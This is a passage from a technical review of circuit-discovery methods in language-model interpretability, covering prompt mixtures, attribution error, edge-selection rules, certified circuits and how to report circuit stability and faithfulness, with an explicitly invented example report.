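The same thing can happen to the edge with effects of 0 and 1. Its average of 0.5 may be high enough to put it in the circuit, along with edges that matter only to the other half of the prompts. The resulting circuit would work on all the prompts, but a researcher who interpreted it as one algorithm would describe something the model never does.

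To separate mixtures without knowing the groups in advance, Rai and colleagues clustered the prompts by their edge scores and then found a circuit for each cluster. The clustering separated prompts from different tasks perfectly and mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that hadn't transferred in either direction. For four of those pairs, the circuits worked clearly better on one variant than on the other, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups of prompts produced such a difference in two of the seven pairs.

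For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random groups. The clustering also used the known number of variants as the number of clusters, which wouldn't be available for a new dataset. Clusters are best treated as suggestions that still need a transfer test.

### The same heads with different inputs

Circuits differ more between prompts when they are made up of individual neurons than when they are made up of heads and MLP blocks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined six tasks in five models. For each prompt, it selected the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores, and the task circuit consisted of those selected on at least half of the prompts. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single prompt with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. For individual neurons in the MLP layers, the figures were 3.9% and 4.5%.

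The high figures are consistent with the near-zero overlap Wu and colleagues found, because the same heads and MLP blocks can be connected by different edges. The high figures may also reflect components that the model needs for almost everything. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, and removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task about as much as removing its own circuit.

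*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a head that does the same job with different inputs. The paper's method, ACC++, traces a circuit for a single prompt without a corrupted version to compare it with. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer. To explain why each attention head attends to a particular word, it splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components, and splits each contribution into directions that the head can read. It then removes the most important pieces one by one, recalculating the attention weight each time, until the head no longer attends to that word. The removed pieces become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them.

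On IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, the circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clusters, one for each name order, with no clear differences between wordings. In Pythia-160M, the clusters mostly followed the wording. So even for the same task, a grouping of prompts that works for one model may be wrong for another.

Head 9.9, which copies the correct name into the answer, is involved in both of GPT-2's clusters. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", which helps head 9.9 find the name. When the correct name comes first, this signal can't identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about the structure of the sentence. Such descriptions are only suggestive, but the head's inputs clearly differed between the two cases.

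This method probably finds more variation than edge patching would, because Franco and colleagues count a connection as different if it carries information in a different direction, even when it links the same two components. Their circuits also explain where the heads attend, not the exact effect of each edge on the logit difference.

### Could attribution error create the groups?

Nearly all of this evidence depends on gradient estimates. Wu and colleagues used their own gradient method, CEAP; Rai and colleagues mainly used EAP-IG; and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used EAP-IG and RelP. In that last paper, the two methods found quite different circuits for the same task, with an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, less than the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. ACC++ also uses gradients to decide which pieces to remove first, but it calculates exactly how removing them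 affects attention.

Random errors can't easily explain the two groups in GPT-2 small, because they would also have reduced the overlap within each group. But errors that depend on the template could explain them. Suppose an edge has an exact effect of 1 in two templates, but attention is saturated in one of them, so the estimates are 0.9 and 0.1. Only one of the two circuits would then include the edge, and the model would appear to use two mechanisms.

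Transfer tests partly avoid this problem because running a circuit is a real intervention on the model. If a circuit fails on a new variant, the failure is real, but it may have happened because the estimator missed an edge that both variants need.

Rai and colleagues checked task mixing once without gradients, by directly measuring the effect of removing each edge in GPT-2 small on IOI and sequence completion. The circuit for each task again failed on the other, while a circuit from the mixed data scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion. This confirms that mixing can happen even with exact scores, but these two tasks differ much more than two templates of the same task do.

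Checking whether two groups really differ takes fairly little compute. If each group's circuit has 100 edges that the other lacks, patching these 200 edges on 50 prompts from each group takes 20,000 patched runs, or 20 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. Edges whose exact averages differ clearly between the groups are evidence of a real difference in the model. If the exact averages are similar and only the estimates differ, the estimator produced the grouping.

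### Why paraphrased datasets can agree

Méloux and colleagues found high average overlap between circuits from paraphrased data (0.80, compared with about 0.43 for the bootstrap), which seems to contradict the finding that circuits depend on templates. Wu and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that paper, say it shows that paraphrasing can lead to dramatically different circuits. The averages don't support such a strong claim.

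Both results could be right because they address different questions. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from whole datasets, and Wu and colleagues list them among researchers who usually average over several templates. If every paraphrased dataset contains a similar mix of wordings, the averages will be similar. The edge with effects of 0 and 1 would have a mean of about 0.5 in each dataset, so the circuits would match. If each dataset contained only one wording, the mean could be 1 in one dataset and 0 in another.

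The type of paraphrase also matters. Franco and colleagues found that the order of the names changes GPT-2's circuits much more than the wording does. A paraphrase that keeps the name order might therefore leave the circuit almost unchanged in GPT-2 small but not in Pythia-160M.

To find out whether wording changes the circuit, a researcher would need to find circuits on datasets that each use only one wording, then compare the overlap between different wordings with the overlap between separate samples of the same wording. If the overlap is much lower between different wordings, the wording changes the circuit. High overlap between datasets that mix wordings can't show that the model handles every wording the same way.

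### Opposite effects at different words

Mixing can also occur within a single prompt. An edge carries a separate vector for every token (a word or part of a word), and standard EAP sums the scores across positions. Suppose an edge scores 0.4 at "Mary" and −0.4 at the second "John". Its total score is zero, so it drops out of the circuit even though it affects the calculation at both positions.

An edge can get a score of zero because its contributions at two positions cancel. If the contributions add up, patching the edge at all positions at once would also have zero effect, so the score isn't necessarily an attribution error. Taking absolute values before averaging over prompts doesn't help, because the scores have already cancelled within each prompt.

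*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) proposes position-aware EAP, which keeps the scores for different positions separate. In the example, the researcher would see one positive and one negative score and could include both. Prompts often differ in length, so comparing roles, such as "first name" or "second mention of the giver", makes more sense than comparing the fifth token of every prompt.

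EAP calculates a score for each position before adding them up, so keeping the scores separate needs no extra passes through the model. Exact patching takes more compute because each position needs its own run. For prompts of 15 tokens, GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges become 487,365 combinations of edge and position. A researcher could limit the exact measurements to edges that have large scores of opposite signs at different positions.

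### One circuit, several circuits or a narrower task

A single averaged circuit is reasonable for questions about average performance on a fixed set of prompts, such as which edges one could remove without making the model much worse overall. It also uses all the data. If an edge's effects vary around a single mean with a standard deviation of 0.5, splitting 100 prompts into two equal groups raises the standard error of the mean from 0.05 to 0.07 in each group. Splitting without good evidence of a mixture therefore makes circuits less stable.

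The main danger of averaging is that it can hide effects that occur on only a small group of prompts. If an edge has an effect of 1 on 5% of the prompts and none on the rest, its average effect is only 0.05. The circuit may then exclude the edge, even though the model depends on it for those prompts.

Separate circuits are better for explaining how the model works, especially if neither group's circuit works on the other group. If one circuit works on both, the researcher may need only that one, though it could still combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues argue that a circuit's boundaries should follow the model's own computation instead of a task people defined. With separate circuits, the researcher must decide which one applies to a new prompt, which is easy if the groups depend on name order but much harder if they come from clusters that nobody can describe.

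The researcher can also narrow the task, for example to IOI prompts in which the correct name comes second, though the conclusions then apply to fewer prompts. Punzo and colleagues did something similar by using a single template and filtering their prompts, and their circuits were unusually stable.

Wu and colleagues suggest going further and defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. That might fit the model better than human categories do, but the claim that one circuit performs the task would then be true by definition. It seems better to narrow the task by a visible property of the prompts and then test whether one circuit is enough.

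They also argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the task can be phrased in an unlimited number of ways. This is a good reason to distrust claims about untested phrasings. But an unlimited number of templates doesn't imply an unlimited number of circuits, and their own SVA prompts formed only two groups in GPT-2 small. If existing circuits work on all 30 new templates drawn at random from a larger collection, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the templates in that collection need another circuit. This result wouldn't extend to every way of phrasing the task in English.

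## Selecting edges and reporting a circuit under uncertainty

The scores still vary somewhat even with a narrower task and a better estimator, so the researcher has to choose edges despite this variation. A selection rule can make the circuit more repeatable, but it can't correct a systematic error in the scores, because that error is the same in every sample. Selecting edges for consistency would mean relying on the invented edge's estimated average of 0.3, although its population effect is 1.0.

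### Removing edges whose scores change sign

An edge's score is unreliable if it is positive in one sample and negative in another. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, calculated EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the same data. After excluding edges whose average score was almost exactly zero, they found scores of both signs for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen2.5-0.5B on the multiple-choice task MCQA. A score that changes sign between samples is small compared with its sampling error, so most of these edges would probably never enter a small circuit.

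Their filter removes such edges before selection. They draw ten bootstrap datasets and calculate each edge's average score on each one. If these ten averages have mean $\bar{a}$ and standard deviation $s$, the edge stays only if the interval

$$\bar{a} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{10}}$$

lies entirely beyond a fixed threshold, on either the positive or the negative side.

This interval is too narrow. Each of the ten numbers is already an average over a full-sized dataset, so $s$ is an estimate of the standard error. Dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ gives the precision of the mean of ten bootstraps, which improves with every extra bootstrap even without new data. If the threshold is zero, an edge with no population effect would pass more than half the time with ten bootstraps and about 95% of the time with 1,000. Leaving out the division and using a few hundred bootstraps would reduce this to about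 5%.

The next table shows how the filter affects CPR (recovered performance, higher is better) and CMD (distance from the full model, lower is better) on the validation data.

| Model and task | CPR without filter | CPR with filter | CMD without filter | CMD with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
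| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MCQA | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Easy | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The filter improved CPR in all six settings but worsened CMD in four, sometimes by a lot. This may be partly because it keeps edges with consistently negative scores, which can then make up too much of the circuit. When Nikankin and colleagues also required a minimum share of positive edges, CMD for Qwen on IOI fell from 0.285 to 0.157, which was still far worse than without the filter. They did not test whether the filter makes circuits more stable.

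Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. The totals rose significantly, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. They suspect that the attribution scores don't accurately reflect the edges' true importance. If they are right, better selection can't make circuits much more faithful until the scores improve.

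A sign filter can also remove real effects. It would probably drop an edge that helps with one name order and hurts with the other, even though the edge matters on every prompt. Méloux and colleagues suggest that future methods could penalise edges whose scores vary across the dataset, but this has the same problem. It's better to look for groups of prompts before using either method.

### Voting on each edge

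Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a stricter rule that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It works with any discovery method and has four steps:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a probability of 60%, independently of the others.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
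4. Include a component if the votes show, with 99.9% confidence, that the method selects it in more than 95% of such runs. Exclude it if they show the same for leaving it out. Otherwise, abstain.

The final circuit contains only the included components. The guarantee concerns small changes to the dataset, where adding, removing or replacing one example counts as one edit. If the deletion probability is $p$ and the required share of votes is $\tau$, it covers up to

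$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

edits. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the settings in the experiments, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single edit.

In 60% of runs, step 1 deletes the changed example, so the change can affect the decision in at most 40% of runs. A component with more than 95% of the votes therefore keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority but may fall short of the 95% needed for inclusion. According to the paper's theorem, the decision to include or exclude a component can't change, but the proof only shows that the majority stays the same. In the worst case, changing one example and rerunning the procedure could make it abstain on a component it had included.

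One edit is also a small change compared with drawing a new sample, which might replace all 100 pairs. Covering five edits with the same voting threshold would require deleting about 89% of the data in each run, leaving 11 of 100 pairs. The guarantee therefore can't replace the bootstrap for estimating how much the circuit would change with another sample.

The 99.9% confidence level applies to each component separately. Over 32,491 edges, this allows up to 32 wrong decisions on average. Anani and colleagues note that dividing the error rate by the number of components gives a guarantee for all of them together. For GPT-2 small, this correction would require an edge to appear in about 98% of the 1,000 runs instead of 97%, so there is little reason not to use it.

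Most of the tests use image classifiers, but Anani and colleagues also certified EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small on IOI, a harder version of IOI, and Greater-Than. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than the uncertified ones, with the same or higher accuracy. On images, certified circuits usually overlapped more than uncertified ones when the researchers repeated the discovery on a different kind of image. This overlap is better evidence of practical stability than the guarantee, because the datasets differed by far more than one edit.

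The accuracy results are harder to interpret. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full image model recognised 9% of the objects, while the certified circuits recognised 94%. The circuits must therefore have given a different answer from the model on at least 85% of the photographs, which makes them unfaithful by the definition used here, although Anani and colleagues count the higher accuracy as an improvement. Each circuit was also tested for accuracy on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% on crocodiles.

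Voting can't correct attribution error either. Suppose a circuit has room for one more edge, and the candidates are the invented edge and a second edge whose estimated and exact effects both average 0.6. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.4 across 100 pairs, deleting 60% of the pairs typically shifts the average difference by only 0.05. The second edge wins almost every vote, and the procedure certifies that the invented edge is outside the circuit, although the invented edge has the larger exact effect. If the second edge's estimates average 0.28 instead, the invented edge wins about two thirds of the votes, so the procedure abstains on both edges and leaves the last place empty.

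Running EAP or EAP-IG 1,000 times needn't take much computation. Their scores are averages over pairs, so a researcher who has stored every edge's score on every pair only needs to recalculate the averages and repeat the selection. The same applies to the bootstrap.

### Counting over thresholds instead of samples

Votes can also show how much a circuit depends on the analyst's choices. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) starts from a graph for a single prompt, whose nodes are learned features instead of attention heads. It prunes this graph with several combinations of node and edge thresholds and calculates the share of combinations in which each edge survives. Edges that survive in every combination form the core, those that survive in at least half but not all are contingent, and the rest count as noise.

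If each combination of thresholds were stricter than the last, the core would equal the strictest circuit, so Parekh pairs a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, and vice versa. With nine combinations, the core contained on average 81% of the graph's total edge weight in Gemma-2-2B and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B. It was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived under at least one combination.

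CIRCUS addresses neither source of instability directly. It uses one prompt, so it can't measure how effects vary between prompts. Every combination also prunes the same graph, so an error in an edge's weight affects all of them. Parekh states that the survival frequency carries no formal guarantee. In a patching test on 20 prompts, the core's nodes moved the output towards another prompt's answer much more than the same number of random nodes (19.4 against 6.8). But the rank correlation between an edge's survival frequency and the effect of removing it was only 0.29, so the frequency is a poor substitute for measuring effects.

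Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the method to produce 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, then counted how often each edge appeared. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. The most frequent, from one of the last MLP layers to the output, was in 91.5% of the circuits, and the edge from head 9.9 to the output was in 83.9%. By Parekh's definitions, the core would be empty, 44 edges would be contingent, and the other 420 would be noise. These frequencies depend on which settings the researcher includes and how often, so they aren't probabilities that an edge belongs in the circuit.

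### Intervals for a finished circuit

A separate question is how well a circuit performs once the researcher has chosen it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats its performance as a population average to be estimated from a sample of prompts. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers, and then gives each test a score between 0 and 1. For a number of tests $n$ that the researcher fixes in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of

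$$\text{average score} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2n}},$$

which is ±0.03 for 2,000 tests.

Researchers often check the results early and stop testing once they seem good enough. The interval then no longer has 95% coverage, because each check is another chance for it to miss the true value. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, whose coverage holds for all values of $n$ at once. The Hoeffding version widens the interval to ±0.07 at 2,000 tests.

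A second version uses a betting argument and gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each candidate value $m$ of the true average, imagine someone who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that $m$ is wrong. After $n$ tests with scores $Y_t$, the capital is

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big),$$

where the bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier results. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. One can therefore rule out any $m$ for which it does. Suppose every score is 0.97, the candidate is 0.90, and the bet is 0.5, the largest the method allows. Each test multiplies the capital by 1.035, so it passes 20 after 88 tests.

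The experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small gave similar numbers. A circuit of 13 heads had an average score of 0.972. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the true average was at least 0.90, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,875. After 2,000 tests, the betting interval was about ±0.005.

The scores are weaker evidence about the circuit than these narrow intervals suggest. Asiaee ran the corrupted prompt, replaced the chosen heads' outputs with those from the clean prompt, and measured how much of the original logit difference returned. A circuit of just three name-copying heads scored 0.964. But their clean outputs already contain the correct name, so this shows that the heads pass on the answer, not that they can find it. Asiaee also clips each score to between 0 and 1, so a circuit that recovers 300% of the behaviour on a prompt gets the same score as one that recovers exactly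 100%.

The same method works for circuit error, which is a stricter test. Each prompt scores 0 or 1, so no clipping is necessary. The prompts must be new, because a circuit tends to do better on the data used to find it. A researcher who tests several circuits and reports the best should also divide the 5% error rate by the number of circuits tested.

Very different circuits can pass the same test, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the circuit is stable or unique. Asiaee similarly distinguishes estimating a quantity reliably from knowing whether the proposed explanation captures the model's causal structure.

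### How much overlap is enough?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets as a minimum standard for calling a circuit stable. They leave a principled threshold to broader discussion. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only SVA in GPT-2 small meets the standard, and its circuit has a single edge. The next highest average is 0.69.

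Because the index depends on circuit size, a fixed threshold of 0.8 allows only two edges to change in a circuit of 20 edges, but about 110 in a circuit of 1,000. For a circuit of ten edges or fewer, it seems better to report how often each edge appears instead of using a threshold. For a large circuit, the threshold should probably be higher, and the researcher should check that the edges that change are weak.

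To check whether two circuits disagree mainly about weak edges, we can weight the index by dividing the summed scores of the shared edges by the summed scores of all edges in either circuit. If the weighted index is much higher than the ordinary one, the disagreement is mainly about weak edges. Méloux and colleagues mention that weighted measures might reveal a stable core. But the weights come from the same estimates, so an important edge with a badly underestimated score would get little weight.

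Researchers can also easily meet the bar by dropping every edge that appears in fewer than 95% of the bootstrap circuits. The remaining edges overlap almost perfectly, but the model may still depend on some of the removed ones. Researchers should therefore compute the index before dropping these edges and measure faithfulness afterward.

### An example report

The table below reports an invented analysis of IOI in GPT-2 small. The signs of the scores are reversed, so helpful edges have positive scores. Each error is the exact effect minus the estimate.

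| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Edges that support the correct name on prompts from eight templates |
| Data | 400 pairs, 50 per template, half with the correct name first |
| Measurement | Third name in place of the giver's; corrupted values patched into the clean run; logit difference |
| Selection | EAP-IG with five steps, plain average, 40 edges with the largest absolute averages |
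| Edge averages, 95% intervals | Strongest edge 0.52 (0.47 to 0.57); 40th edge 0.030 (0.024 to 0.036); 41st edge 0.029 (0.023 to 0.035); full list in a data file |
| Inclusion frequency, 1,000 bootstraps | 30 circuit edges in at least 95%, the other ten in 50% to 95%; 12 edges outside the circuit in 5% to 50% |
| Overlap | Average Jaccard index 0.81 at 40 edges, so about four edges differ; weighted index 0.94 |
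| Exact check, circuit edges | All 40 edges on 50 new pairs: average error 0.02, error variance across pairs 0.0025; 37 edges with an exact average above 0.03 |
| Exact check, other edges | Exact average above 0.03 for 2 of 60 sampled from the next 460, and for none of 100 sampled from the remaining 31,991 |
| Faithfulness on new data | 0.88 on 200 new pairs from the same templates, with a circuit error of 7% (4% to 11%); 0.74 on 100 pairs from two new templates |
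| Settings varied | 29 of 40 edges shared with EAP, 35 with the median instead of the average; faithfulness 0.71 with 20 edges and 0.93 with 80 |

This circuit barely passes the threshold of 0.8. Its score isn't higher because ten places in the circuit are uncertain, as the inclusion frequencies show, and the 40th and 41st edges have almost the same average. A fair description would name the 30 stable edges and list the other 22 candidates separately.

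The exact check shows that the estimates missed some edges, which none of the bootstrap results could show. Two of the 60 edges sampled from the 460 just below the circuit have exact effects large enough for inclusion, which suggests that the group contains about 15 such edges. None of the 100 edges sampled from the rest has a large enough effect, but the rest could still contain up to about 940 that do, at 95% confidence. The researcher could patch all 460 edges on 50 pairs, which takes 23,000 runs, and then select the circuit again.

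The entry for error variance is the variance of each edge's error across pairs, averaged over the 40 edges. Its square root is 0.05, so 50 pairs determine one edge's average error to within about 0.007. Large errors of opposite sign could cancel in an average over all edges, so the data file should also give the error for each edge.

The bootstrap in this example draws pairs from the same eight templates, so its intervals don't account for variation across other wordings. Drawing whole templates with replacement would include that variation, but eight templates are too few to estimate it precisely. The drop in faithfulness from 0.88 to 0.74 on new templates is more informative, and it supports limiting the claim to the original wordings.

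### When compute is short

Describing the data and the method requires no further runs of the model, and the intervals, inclusion frequencies and overlap can all be computed from the stored scores. There is no good reason to leave these entries out, even for a large model. Using 1,000 bootstrap resamples instead of 100 also takes little time, and it reduces the standard error of a 50% inclusion frequency from 5 percentage points to 1.6.

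The held-out test comes next because it shows whether the circuit works, regardless of how the researcher chose it. Each pair needs three runs (one clean, one corrupted and one with the circuit), so testing 200 pairs takes 600 runs.

The full exact check in the table takes 10,000 patched runs. A smaller version with the 40 circuit edges and 20 pairs takes 800 and still measures the systematic error on those edges reasonably well, but it can't find important edges outside the circuit. If there is compute for another 800 runs, it would be worth using the same pairs to patch the 40 edges ranked just below the circuit.

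Variations in settings can be cut first, except for a comparison with one other estimator. A sweep over noise amplitudes, which Méloux and colleagues also recommend, can wait unless the claim covers different strengths of corruption. A researcher who can't run any exact patches can still report that the circuit is faithful on new prompts, but shouldn't present the edge scores as measured causal effects.
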